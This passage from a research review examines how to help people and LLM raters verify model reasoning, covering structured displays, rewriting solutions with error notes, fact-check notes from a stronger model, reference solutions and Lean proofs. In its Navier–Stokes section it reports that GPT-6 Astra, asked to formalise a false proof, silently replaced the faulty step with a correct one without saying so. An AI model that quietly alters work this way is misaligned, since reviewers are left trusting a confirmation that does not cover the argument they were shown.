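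Adding structure to plain text can also make it harder to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats. Some of the solutions contained an inserted error. With ordinary step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the model wrote a plan before carrying it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. When it split the problem into subproblems, they were 90.5% and 20.8%. The subproblem format had the highest rate of false alarms, but more participants chose it as the best for locating errors than chose any other format.

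These percentages come from small groups. A rate of 7.7% fits 2 false alarms in 26 judgements and 20.8% fits 5 in 24, so the difference could be only three judgements. The gap in localisation between the plan format and ordinary text is larger and harder to dismiss. But each format came from a different prompt, so the wording and amount of detail varied along with the structure. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats and could have caught some errors by comparing them.

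Graphs may stop helping as solutions get longer. The solutions in Zhou and colleagues' study had at most seven steps, while the raw reasoning of current models can run to hundreds. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) designed three layouts for such reasoning. They dropped the graph after a pilot with four experts, because crossing lines made it no easier to follow than a plain sequence. The other two layouts group the reasoning into phases with summaries. They helped 18 participants describe the model's strategy, but not judge its answers. There was hardly any room to improve, since participants were right in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, compared with 16 and 17 with the layouts.

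In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) kept the graph and added automatic error flags. Sixteen users rated the system highly for locating errors, but the researchers didn't compare it with plain text. One user complained that with many crossing lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". In a separate test, the flags caught 80% of the faulty steps, but only 31% of the flagged steps were faulty.

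### Why layout might help people when rewording didn't help models

The gains in the undergraduate study are compatible with the falls in v_bal that Zhu and colleagues measured after style rewrites on GSM8K. The undergraduate study used human raters, while Zhu and colleagues used LLM raters. The interventions also differ. The displays add a summary of the question, and the graph must show where every result comes from, whereas a style rewrite can leave the source of the $5 as vague as before.

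The scoring could also affect whether a display appears to help. A display that made readers more suspicious of every solution would raise verdict accuracy in a set where 90% of the solutions are wrong, but it would not change v_bal. A display that improved only localisation would also leave v_bal unchanged.

To separate these explanations, a study would need people and LLM raters to judge the same justifications, half of them correct and half with natural errors. Each justification could appear in four versions: the original text, the Structured rewrite, the original with a summary of the question, and the original with a list of links such as "$5 discount: from 25% and the $20 note". People could see the links as a graph.

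| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The rewrite helps people but not LLM raters | The two kinds of rater use layout differently |
| The rewrite helps neither, but the links help both | The links add information that rewording doesn't |
| The summary helps people as much as the links do | Readers mainly need a reminder of the question |
| People reject more right and wrong answers alike | The display makes them more suspicious |

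The experiment would need about 550 verdicts on wrong answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 73.5% to 80.6% in the share of wrong answers rejected. If each person judged eight right and eight wrong answers in one version, the human half of the experiment would need about 280 people.

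## Rewriting a solution after comparing it with others

A rewriter can search a solution for likely mistakes and mark them in the text, whereas an interactive display leaves the reader to find them. Reflect-and-rephrase, Zhu and colleagues' main rewriting method for mathematics, finds likely mistakes by comparing a solution with other attempts at the same problem. If one solution to the pens problem takes off a discount of $5 and the others take off $2, at least one solution is wrong, and the rewriter can mark the discount as a likely mistake.

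There is some evidence that comparing solutions helps models check mathematics. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) note that models often overlook mistakes in a solution but can recognise them once they know where to look. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, write 200 solutions to each problem, score them all for correctness and submit the best. When the leading solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model also compared them in pairs, finding where they diverged and deciding which was right at each point. These comparisons raised the number of problems solved from 457 to 467 on MATH500, and from 125 to 135 on 200 problems from LiveBench Math, another mathematics benchmark. On MATH500, submitting the most common answer solved 460 problems, slightly more than the method solved without comparisons. Each figure comes from a single run,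 so the exact gains are uncertain.

### The two prompts

Reflect-and-rephrase calls the rewriter twice. In the main results the rewriter is Tulu3.1-8B, the same small model that wrote the style rewrites.

1. In the reflect step, the rewriter gets the question, the solution and *k* alternative solutions. The prompt asks whether the final answers agree, which steps or assumptions differ, and which reasoning seems more reliable. The rewriter must then say whether the answer is likely correct, uncertain or likely wrong. If it has doubts, it must name the problematic steps and suggest what they should have been.
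2. In the rephrase step, the rewriter gets the question, the original solution and its own analysis, but no longer sees the alternatives. The prompt tells it to make possible errors visible instead of arguing for the answer. It should note likely errors in the steps themselves and word uncertain steps tentatively. It has to keep the final answer, and it may not mention the analysis or the alternatives.

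Zhu and colleagues don't give the value of *k* or say which model wrote the alternatives in their description of the method. The alternatives could have come from the 20 solutions per question that they sampled from each model in a separate experiment, but this is a guess. Both details affect how often the alternatives contain the same mistake as the solution.

The ban on mentioning the alternatives makes the result read like an ordinary solution, but a reader who sees "this step may be wrong" can't tell whether one other attempt disagreed or all of them did.

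### The pens problem, rewritten

Suppose the rewriter gets the wrong pens solution and four alternatives that all answer $14. Its analysis might say that the answers disagree, that the alternatives take 25% of the $8 price, and that the $5 in step 2 is probably wrong because it is 25% of the $20 note. The rewritten solution might then be:

> 1. Twelve pens make 4 sets of 3, and 4 × $2 = $8.
> 2. This solution takes off $5 for the 25% discount, so Maya pays $3. This is likely an error because $5 is 25% of her $20 note. The discount should apply to the $8 price, which would make the discount $2.
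> 3. With the $5 discount, Maya's change is $20 − $3 = $17.

A reader can check the objection in step 2 against the question. (The result is an odd thing to show a user, since it argues against its own answer.)

A weaker rewrite might say only that the discount "appears to be $5, though this may be inconsistent", which gives the reader nothing to check. The rewriter could also flag the wrong step. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, six models were given a correct solution and asked to find the first wrong step in a student's solution. The best model found it in 64.1% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 49.7% of those to harder problems from MATH. When the student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to pick a step much too late in the solution. In the pens problem, a similar mistake could put the warning on the final subtraction, which is correct. Tulu3.1-8B is much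 smaller than most of those models, and it isn't told which alternative is right.

The alternatives also need to be similar enough to compare. When the researchers replaced the reference solution with a corrected version of the student's own working, Llama3.1-405B's success rate on the harder problems rose from 39.5% to 47.9%. An alternative to the pens solution might calculate 75% of $8 directly, giving $6. This would show that the answer is wrong, but it doesn't include a discount to compare with the $5.

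### Effects on v_bal

The table shows how reflect-and-rephrase changed v_bal and its four cells, with the same three LLM raters as before.

| Benchmark | Model | v_bal | FP | TN | FN | TP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | +0.027 | +0.071 | +0.024 | +0.001 | +0.012 |
| GSM8K | Tulu3.1-8B | +0.048 | +0.182 | −0.031 | +0.033 | +0.008 |
| GSM8K | OLMo2-7B | +0.083 | +0.168 | +0.025 | +0.087 | +0.054 |
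| MATH500 | Llama3.1-8B | +0.040 | +0.114 | +0.113 | −0.050 | −0.019 |
| MATH500 | Tulu3.1-8B | +0.024 | +0.066 | +0.046 | −0.011 | −0.005 |
| MATH500 | OLMo2-7B | +0.061 | +0.056 | +0.007 | +0.107 | +0.073 |

v_bal rose for every model on both benchmarks, by 0.047 on average. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps raters identify wrong answers, without making right answers harder to judge. This is a fair description of most of the table. The FP score rose in all six rows, by 0.110 on average, and accounts for more than half of the total gain. Gains in the TN cell were smaller and less regular.

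OLMo2-7B on MATH500 doesn't fit this description, because its largest gains were on right answers. Comparison may not be the main reason for those gains, because the Professional rewrite, which involved no alternative solutions, had already raised this model's FN score by 0.083 and its TP score by 0.056. OLMo2-7B's correct solutions may be hard to follow, so that any tidying by Tulu3.1-8B helps.

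On MATH500, raters rejected about 11 percentage points more of Llama3.1-8B's wrong answers in both cells, but they also rejected 5 points more of its right answers in the FN cell and 2 points more in the TP cell, presumably because some of the rewriter's doubts were about correct work. Raters' acceptance of wrong answers still fell by more than their acceptance of right ones, so they became better at telling the two apart, not only more suspicious.

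Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Averaging the two cells on each side, raters gained 0.1135 on wrong answers and lost 0.0345 on right ones. If the model is right with probability *a*, the change in the rater's plain accuracy is roughly

> (1 − a) × 0.1135 − a × 0.0345

This is positive for Llama3.1-8B, which answers under half of MATH500 correctly, but turns negative once *a* passes about 0.77. At 95%, the rater would lose 2.7 points of accuracy. A better rewriter might raise fewer false doubts, and the losses in the other rows are smaller or zero. Even so, a method tuned on weak models could easily harm users of a strong model more than it helps them.

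### Are the gains larger than the noise?

The v_bal of a model's original justifications varies between Zhu and colleagues' experiments, in some cases by more than reflect-and-rephrase raised it.

| Benchmark | Model | Original, in this experiment | Original, in other experiments | After reflect-and-rephrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 0.773 | 0.804 | 0.800 |
| GSM8K | Tulu3.1-8B | 0.757 | 0.788, 0.839 | 0.805 |
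| GSM8K | OLMo2-7B | 0.736 | 0.760, 0.781 | 0.819 |
| MATH500 | Llama3.1-8B | 0.763 | 0.764 | 0.803 |
| MATH500 | Tulu3.1-8B | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.802 |
| MATH500 | OLMo2-7B | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.795 |

In every row, the original justifications got their lowest score in the rewriting experiment. The rewritten versions had the highest score in four of the six rows. In the other two, Llama3.1-8B and Tulu3.1-8B on GSM8K, the original justifications did as well or better in another experiment.

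The gain would be real if the rewriting experiment happened to use answers that were harder to judge, because both versions would have the same disadvantage. But if the raters happened to misjudge the original wording unusually often, some of the gain would be due to chance rather than the rewriting.

The FP cells on GSM8K are also small, so Tulu3.1-8B's rise of 0.182 means each rater caught roughly two more mistakes. The consistency across rows is more persuasive, since v_bal rose in all six. If the rows were independent and v_bal were equally likely to rise or fall in each, six rises would have a probability of 1 in 64. The rows aren't fully independent, though, because they share raters and a rewriter.

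The Professional rewrite is a useful second baseline because it came from the same rewriter. Reflect-and-rephrase scored 0.067 to 0.098 higher than this baseline on GSM8K, but only 0.012 to 0.035 higher on MATH500. So the method probably improves v_bal for these raters, and looking for errors seems to help more on problems the rewriter can mostly solve itself.

### When the alternatives make the same mistake

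Comparison can't expose an error that every solution contains. Suppose each of four alternatives independently repeats the same wrong answer with probability *p*. Then

> P(at least three agree) = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

With *p* = 0.7, this is 4 × 0.343 × 0.3 + 0.240 ≈ 0.65. So about two times in three, at least three alternatives would also give Maya $17, and the rewriter might well label the answer likely correct. The table shows how quickly this probability changes with *p*.

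| Chance that each alternative repeats the answer | At least three of four agree | At least one of four disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 34% |

The last column is somewhat encouraging, because even when the alternatives repeat a wrong answer 70% of the time, at least one usually disagrees, and the reflect prompt calls for the more reliable reasoning instead of the more common answer. But the same table applies to right answers, so if the alternatives repeat a right answer 70% of the time, at least one disagrees in 76% of cases. A rewriter that raised a doubt at every disagreement would mark most of these right answers as suspect. To avoid this, it has to work out which side is correct or rely on right answers being repeated more often than wrong ones.

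Zhao and colleagues give a striking example from the AIME, a US school competition. The problem asks how many triples of nonnegative integers satisfy *a* + *b* + *c* = 300 and

> a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000

The two conditions reduce to (100 − *a*)(100 − *b*)(100 − *c*) = 0, so at least one of the numbers must be 100. There are three choices for which one, and 201 ways to split the other 200 between the remaining two. This counts the triple (100, 100, 100) three times instead of once, so the answer is 3 × 201 − 2 = 601. Of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 200 solutions, only one had the answer 601, while 124 had the answer 1, presumably because they included only the triple (100, 100, 100).

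If four alternatives to one of those 124 solutions are drawn at random from the rest, there is about a 51% chance that at least three also answer 1 and a 2% chance that the correct solution is among them. When Gemini scored all 200 solutions, it picked out the correct one, giving it 0.98 compared with 0.36 for the most common answer. A capable checker can therefore overrule a majority once it has seen a correct solution, but Tulu3.1-8B may not be able to. Zhao and colleagues also built a test from pairs of one right and one wrong solution, using cases that had been difficult in their experiments. GPT-4o judged 43.2% of these pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing, while o1-preview judged 84.5% correctly.

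In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent errors, meaning trivia and science questions that a model got wrong in the same way in all 16 attempts. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models got larger, but consistent ones did not. A detector that relies on disagreement between samples worked well on the inconsistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On the consistent ones it scored 0.36 to 0.54, no better than guessing.

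Using a different model to write the alternative solutions could help. Among the questions where Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. A single alternative would probably share the mistake more often than that, because a model can make a mistake in one solution without making it consistently.

Other studies found much more overlap between models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same developer, had the same architecture or were similar in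 size. Agreement was also higher between more accurate models. Multiple-choice questions make overlap more likely because they offer few wrong answers. In open-ended mathematics, arithmetic slips will often lead to different answers, while a tempting misreading, such as taking 25% of the $20 note, may produce the same wrong answer in many solutions.

Shared errors might also explain why reflect-and-rephrase failed on factual questions. Zhu and colleagues tried it on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common human falsehoods. The FP score fell by 0.101 for Llama3.1-8B, 0.167 for OLMo2-7B and 0.225 for Tulu3.1-8B, while raters accepted more right answers. Their explanation is that a rewriter can check calculations for consistency but can't verify separate facts without outside information, so for such questions they use a stronger model as a fact checker. But if the alternative answers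 repeated a popular falsehood, the rewriter would also report agreement and write a more convincing justification for it. The two explanations could both be true, and the second would also apply to mathematics.

A system that has already generated several solutions could show the most common answer instead of keeping the $17 answer. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, doing this raised the number of MATH500 problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved from 426 to 460. The remaining wrong answers would be those that more solutions agreed on than any other answer, and these are the hardest to expose by comparing solutions. Zhu and colleagues had to keep the answer fixed to isolate the effect of the justification, but their gains may shrink considerably in a system that chooses the most common answer first.

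### Checking the step or obeying the note

A rater could use the note about the discount to check step 2, or could answer "No" just from seeing the words "likely an error". v_bal doesn't distinguish between the two.

Such notes may help raters check the steps. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) divides checking into proposing errors and validating them, because a search for errors has to cover the whole solution, whereas a checker given one proposed error only has to decide whether it is real and whether it invalidates the solution. Unlike "This may be inconsistent", a note that names the misapplied discount gives the rater this narrower task.

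However, the reflect prompt makes it easy to pass on a verdict, because it requires an overall judgement of the answer, which then shapes the rewrite. The LLM raters have to reply immediately, so they can't write out a check of the proposed error before deciding.

Zhu and colleagues don't report measuring this, but they could have done so by showing raters the original justification with the rewriter's overall judgement attached and no notes in the steps. If v_bal rose as much as it did with the full rewrite, the marked steps would be adding nothing for these raters.

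They also report no test of a plain vote, which needs no rewriter at all. Suppose a rater sees the answer with a note that says whether it matches the most common answer among many attempts, and always obeys the note. Zhao and colleagues' MATH500 results allow a rough estimate of how well this would do. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 426 of 500 problems right in one attempt and 460 by voting over 200 attempts, so the vote was wrong on 40. In the worst case, the single attempt gave the same wrong answer as the vote on all 40. The note would still expose 34 of the 74 wrong answers and confirm all 426 right ones. If it is equally reliable for answers the rater first accepted and first rejected, then

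> v_bal = ½ × (34/74 + 426/426) ≈ 0.73

The small models' justifications scored about 0.80 after reflect-and-rephrase. The two figures come from different models and very different numbers of attempts, so they don't show which approach is better. But a bare vote can produce a high v_bal without any readable working, so reflect-and-rephrase should have to beat a vote on the same answers.

Another comparison would use the same two prompts without any alternative solutions. Tulu3.1-8B gets about 88% of GSM8K right, compared with 78% for Llama3.1-8B and 75% for OLMo2-7B, so it might find many of their mistakes just by working through the problem while it reflects. Part of the improvement would then come from having a stronger model correct the work of weaker ones. That wouldn't explain why Tulu3.1-8B's own justifications also improved, but a model told to look for errors may catch some of its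 own without seeing other solutions.

Zhao and colleagues did test their components separately. Besides the comparisons, they tried removing an instruction to rewrite each solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs before checking it. On 120 solutions to AIME problems, the checker rejected 11% of right solutions and accepted 12% of wrong ones without the rewriting. With it, both error rates were 7%. On a larger set from MATH, the difference was only 1 or 2 percentage points. The evidence is weak because the AIME solutions covered only six problems, but it suggests that rewriting can help a model check a solution even without a comparison. Their checker could write out its reasoning, while Zhu and colleagues' raters could not.

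Adding false notes would be the most direct way to test whether raters check notes or just obey them. For example, the note "This is likely an error: the 25% should come off the $20 note" could be added to step 2 of the correct pens solution, which answers $14. A rater who checks the claim will dismiss it and accept the answer, while one who obeys warnings will reject the answer. If raters rejected right answers with false notes about as often as wrong answers with true ones, they would be treating the notes as verdicts, however specific the notes looked.

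### What people might do with the warnings

The student participants in Zhu and colleagues' work saw only original justifications, so no human rater judged the output of reflect-and-rephrase. The closest human evidence concerns explanations that contradict themselves, as the rewritten pens solution does, where the discount should be $2 but the answer is still $17.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people two-choice factual questions and showed them an AI response to each. Some of the explanations for wrong answers happened to contain a contradiction. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 30.3% of the time if its explanation contradicted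 itself and 16.7% of the time if it was consistent.

Visible contradictions therefore seem to help, but people still gave the AI's wrong answer about 70% of the time. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong unaided, which partly explains the low scores. They also didn't control where contradictions appeared. All of them came from three of the twelve questions, so people may have done better because those questions were easier.

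In an earlier, smaller part of the study, participants used ChatGPT freely. Those who noticed inconsistencies in its answers often asked more questions. One saw it give two different years for Tesla's first car, spent three more rounds checking individual facts and reached the correct answer. Reflect-and-rephrase might prompt similar checking, but it forbids mentioning the alternatives, which hides the kind of disagreement that led this participant to investigate.

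A warning in a rewritten solution is more explicit than the contradiction about Brazil, because it identifies the suspect step and may correct it. People might therefore catch more errors with it, but they might also reject more correct answers when the warning is mistaken, as the LLM raters seem to have done with Llama3.1-8B's solutions to MATH500. Kim and colleagues couldn't measure that risk, because none of their explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction.

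## Fact checks, reference solutions and formal proofs

When every attempt at a problem makes the same mistake, comparing them can't expose it, but outside information might. A rater could get a stronger model's opinion of each claim, a solution known to be correct, or a machine-checked proof of a step. The model's opinion may be wrong. A known solution gives the correct answer, but the rater still has to find the error. A formal proof is as certain as mathematics allows, but it only establishes the formal statement it proves, which may differ from the intended claim.

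### Notes from a stronger model

Oracle-rephrase is the method that Zhu and colleagues designed for factual questions, where reflect-and-rephrase gave inconsistent results. ("Oracle" means a source that the method treats as reliable.) It has three steps:

1. Tulu3.1-8B lists the checkable claims in a justification, wording each so that it makes sense on its own.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, gets the question, the full response and one claim at a time. It labels the claim correct, incorrect or not verifiable, and briefly explains why.
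3. Tulu3.1-8B rewrites the justification, adding a note in brackets after each claim that Claude marked incorrect or not verifiable. Correct claims get no note, and the final answer stays the same.

The table shows how both methods changed v_bal on the two sets of factual questions.

| Benchmark | Model | Original | Reflect-and-rephrase | Oracle-rephrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama3.1-8B | 0.625 | +0.036 | +0.086 |
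| MMLU | Tulu3.1-8B | 0.657 | 0.000 | +0.066 |
| MMLU | OLMo2-7B | 0.640 | +0.006 | +0.045 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama3.1-8B | 0.636 | +0.007 | +0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | Tulu3.1-8B | 0.685 | −0.069 | +0.038 |
| TruthfulQA | OLMo2-7B | 0.670 | −0.027 | +0.026 |

Zhu and colleagues take these gains as evidence that a small rewriter can't detect false facts without outside help. But the experiment introduced a much stronger model and a separate check of each claim at the same time, so the gains could come from either or both. Claude's prompt included no documents, so the outside help was another model's memory. Running the same three steps with Tulu3.1-8B as the fact checker would show how much the claim-by-claim format contributes.

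On MMLU, most of the gain came from the FP cell, where scores rose by 0.094 to 0.216. On TruthfulQA, the FP score rose by only 0.041 on average. Even with the notes, raters still accepted between 41% and 61% of the wrong answers in this cell. Claude may have missed some falsehoods, or Tulu3.1-8B may have failed to list a false claim or left out a note. Some justifications may contain only true claims that don't support the chosen option. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often each of these happened, or how the notes compare with simply telling raters whether Claude judged the answer correct.

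### What oracle-rephrase would need for mathematics

Zhu and colleagues report no results for oracle-rephrase on GSM8K or MATH500. Their extraction prompt already asks for calculations and reasoning steps, so someone could run the method on mathematics as it stands. The wrong pens solution shows what might go wrong. Tulu3.1-8B could extract these claims:

> Four sets of pens at $2 each cost $8. 25% of $20 is $5. $8 − $5 is $3. $20 − $3 is $17.

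Each of the extracted claims is true, so a checker that judges each claim as worded would approve the whole solution. Claude might still object, because it also sees the question. The extractor would have to keep the role of each number, as in "the discount on the pens is 25% of the $20 note", and record which claims depend on which, as premise links do. If a solution forgot the discount, there would be no claim about it to check, so the checker would have to compare the whole solution with the question.

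The method also needs a model that is better at the problem than the one that wrote the solution. Such a model is easy to find when Llama3.1-8B is solving school math problems, but may not exist when one of the strongest models writes a new proof.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that an AI assistant made human raters more accurate at verifying factual claims. Raters relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own label, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Oracle-rephrase's notes, which report a label's verdict with a short reason, look more like the kind of help that raters over-relied on. In the pens problem, the closest thing to evidence would be the words "12 pens with 25% off" copied from the question and placed beside step 2. No published study seems to have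 measured how accurately people judge mathematical answers with either kind of note.

### Reference solutions

If a reference solution ends in $14 and the model's answer is $17, the rater knows the model is wrong and only has to find the error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* cites older classroom research suggesting that a teacher with a model solution can concentrate on comparing solutions instead of solving the problem.

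The study tested whether this works for language models by asking them to find the first error with no reference, with a reference solution, and with a corrected version of the faulty solution. Each model wrote its own corrected version from the reference solution, changing only what was necessary in the original. The table gives the percentage of first errors each model located.

| Model | Grade school: no reference | Reference | Corrected version | MATH: no reference | Reference | Corrected version |
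|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

The reference added an average of 9 points on grade-school problems and 8 on MATH, excluding Qwen. The corrected version added another 4 and 6 points, respectively, but every model still missed many errors.

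One of the paper's examples shows why a reference can be hard to use. A space station has three identical cylinders, each with 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens, for a total of 72 rooms. The student must find the number of kitchens in the station. The reference divides 72 by 3, subtracts 19 to get 5 kitchens per cylinder, and multiplies by 3 to get 15. The student calls the number of kitchens per cylinder *x*, solves 57 + 3*x* = 72, finds *x* = 5 and gives 5 as the answer. Few of the student's steps have a counterpart in the reference. The corrected version repeats the student's algebra line by line up to *x* = 5 and then adds that the station has 3 × 5 = 15 kitchens, so it first differs from the student's solution at the point of the mistake.

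A further analysis in the paper supports the same conclusion. It compared 13 features of the problem, solution and error as predictors of whether a model found the error. The best predictor was how closely the reference solution matched the student's work up to the error, and the weakest was whether the model could solve the problem itself.

Qwen's corrections were accurate in only 69.6% of the cases that people checked, compared with over 93% for most of the other models. When Qwen had its own corrections to compare against, it located 19.1% of the grade-school errors, far fewer than it did with no correction and barely above the 18.3% expected from guessing.

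Some of the gain may also come from the model having already tried once to find the error when it corrected the solution. Every solution in the study contained an error, so it's unclear how often a correct solution that uses an unusual method would be wrongly flagged.

Still, the results suggest giving a rater a reference that follows the same method in the same order, with matching steps side by side. For the pens problem, it could look like this:

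| Step | Solution | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × $2 = $8 | 4 × $2 = $8 |
| 2 | 25% off is $5, leaving $3 | 25% off is $2, leaving $6 |
| 3 | $20 − $3 = $17 | $20 − $6 = $14 |

The rater can go straight to the first row that differs and ask why one discount is $5 and the other $2. Supplying the original reference as well would help the rater catch a faulty correction.

Nobody seems to have tested this format on people. Zheng and colleagues gave all their annotators a reference, so their results don't show how much the reference helped.

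### Proving a solution one step at a time

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* found that models write proofs containing local errors that they often reject when asked about the same inferences in isolation. This is a reason to check solutions step by step, and a proof assistant can do part of that checking without relying on a model's judgement. A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each line of a proof, written as code by a person or a model, follows from the rules of logic. The one AI researchers use most is Lean.

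Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, applied Lean to ordinary written solutions. GPT-4o translates each step into a formal statement whose assumptions come from the question and earlier steps and whose conclusion is what the step claims. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement, and Lean checks each attempt. Every step ends up in one of four states:

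- GPT-4o judged that the step needed no check.
- The translation failed.
- Lean accepted a proof.
- The prover found no proof.

In one example, *n* leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and a solution replaces (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) with 4 × 6 × 1. The formal statement is that if *n* leaves a remainder of 2, the two products leave the same remainder when divided by 7. The prover handles each factor in turn. The last factor, *n* + 6, leaves the same remainder as 2 + 6 = 8, which is 1.

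Liu and colleagues applied this method to 43,652 steps written by Llama 3.1 for MATH problems. They got well-formed statements for 30,809 steps and proved 25,017 of those. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps that the prover couldn't prove and 51% of all steps. A proved step is therefore only weak evidence that the final answer is right. This is partly expected, because a wrong solution can consist mostly of sound steps.

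A missing proof is ambiguous too. The step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may have failed to find a proof. Liu and colleagues therefore use a small neural network to score each solution from its whole sequence of states, rather than rejecting it for one unproved step. Using these scores to pick the best of five solutions raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on MATH500 from 49.1% to 55.1%. Combining them with a reward model raised it to 60.0%, compared with 58.1% for the best reward model alone. This is a decent way to choose answers, but the score gives a human reader nothing to check. A reader who can tell what the proofs prove might be able to check those instead.

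### A valid proof of a misread step

Step 2 of the wrong pens solution takes off $5 and leaves $3 to pay. A translator could turn it into this:

> Assume: price = 8, note = 20, discount = 0.25 × note
>
> Prove: price − discount = 3

The proof is one line: 8 − 0.25 × 20 = 3. Lean would accept it, and it would be right to, because the conclusion does follow from the assumptions. The trouble is that the third assumption misreads the question. A faithful translation would be:

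> Assume: price = 8, discount = 0.25 × price
>
> Prove: price − discount = 3

This is false, since 8 − 2 = 6, so no prover could prove it. Whether the step passes therefore depends on how the translator fills in what the sentence left out. A translator that tries to make sense of the step may choose the reading that makes it true.

The formal version does help a human reader in one way, by making explicit the assumption "discount = 0.25 × note", which the original sentence left implicit. The line from the $20 note in a dependency graph does the same. Someone who compares the assumptions with the question can catch the mistake, whereas someone who sees only a tick beside step 2 will probably be reassured. Formal checking catches arithmetic slips such as $20 − $6 = $16 under any sensible translation, but it can miss a forgotten discount, because every remaining step may be provable.

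*Safe* illustrates its method with an example whose formal statement doesn't match the step it is meant to express. The problem is to find a digit *N* that makes the number written 21420*N* divisible by 6. The formal statement uses 21420 + *N*, but the number is actually 214200 + *N*. The statement is provable, and the mistake is harmless here because both numbers are divisible by 3 for the same values of *N*. GPT-4o-mini rated 18.6% of the 30,809 formal statements as poor matches for their steps, though no human panel checked those ratings.

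Mismatches are common in translations of whole problems too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) compared the share of translations that Lean accepts as well formed with the share that two LLM judges also consider faithful. For one AI agent, the second share was 29.5 percentage points lower, and human reviewers confirmed 23.8 of those points as real errors. Lean's error messages helped the agent produce more statements that Lean accepted, but nearly half of the increase came from statements that failed the faithfulness test.

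Automated checks can remove some bad translations before a person reads them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) combines an LLM's review with numerical tests and a check for vacuous statements, which hold only trivially, for instance because their assumptions contradict each other. This method accepted fewer incorrect statements than the alternatives tested. But it probably wouldn't catch the misread discount, because 25% of $20 is a consistent assumption. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that LLMs flag most mistranslations but also flag many sound statements, so people still have to make the final decision.

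### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The same questions arise in research mathematics. In 2026 OpenAI proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can start smooth and at rest and still develop a singularity in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company released a paper and a Lean version of the proof, and that GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. According to OpenAI, the result establishes statements C and D of the official Millennium Prize problem.

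Lean checks whether the formal theorem follows from the axioms. A reader still has to confirm that the formal theorem expresses the official problem, and anyone who wants to rely on the written argument has to check that too. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written argument with the Lean proof and finds that they differ. One lemma in the written argument bounds the derivatives of a function up to order *m* using derivatives of another function up to order *m* + 4. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker, needing order *m* + 5, because the two arguments use different infinite sums. Another estimate in the Lean code includes a quantity that doesn't appear in the written version, and it is proved differently.

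Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof confirms the theorem but not the paper's written argument, though they don't claim that the argument is wrong. As an example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof. A reader who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the written one would have accepted a false step.

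In the pens problem, a solution that takes off $2 "because a set of pens costs $2" reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. Lean can easily prove that 20 − (8 − 0.25 × 8) = 14, but this confirms only the $14 and doesn't check the stated reason. A formal proof of the final result can thus settle a rater's verdict without making errors in the solution any easier to locate.

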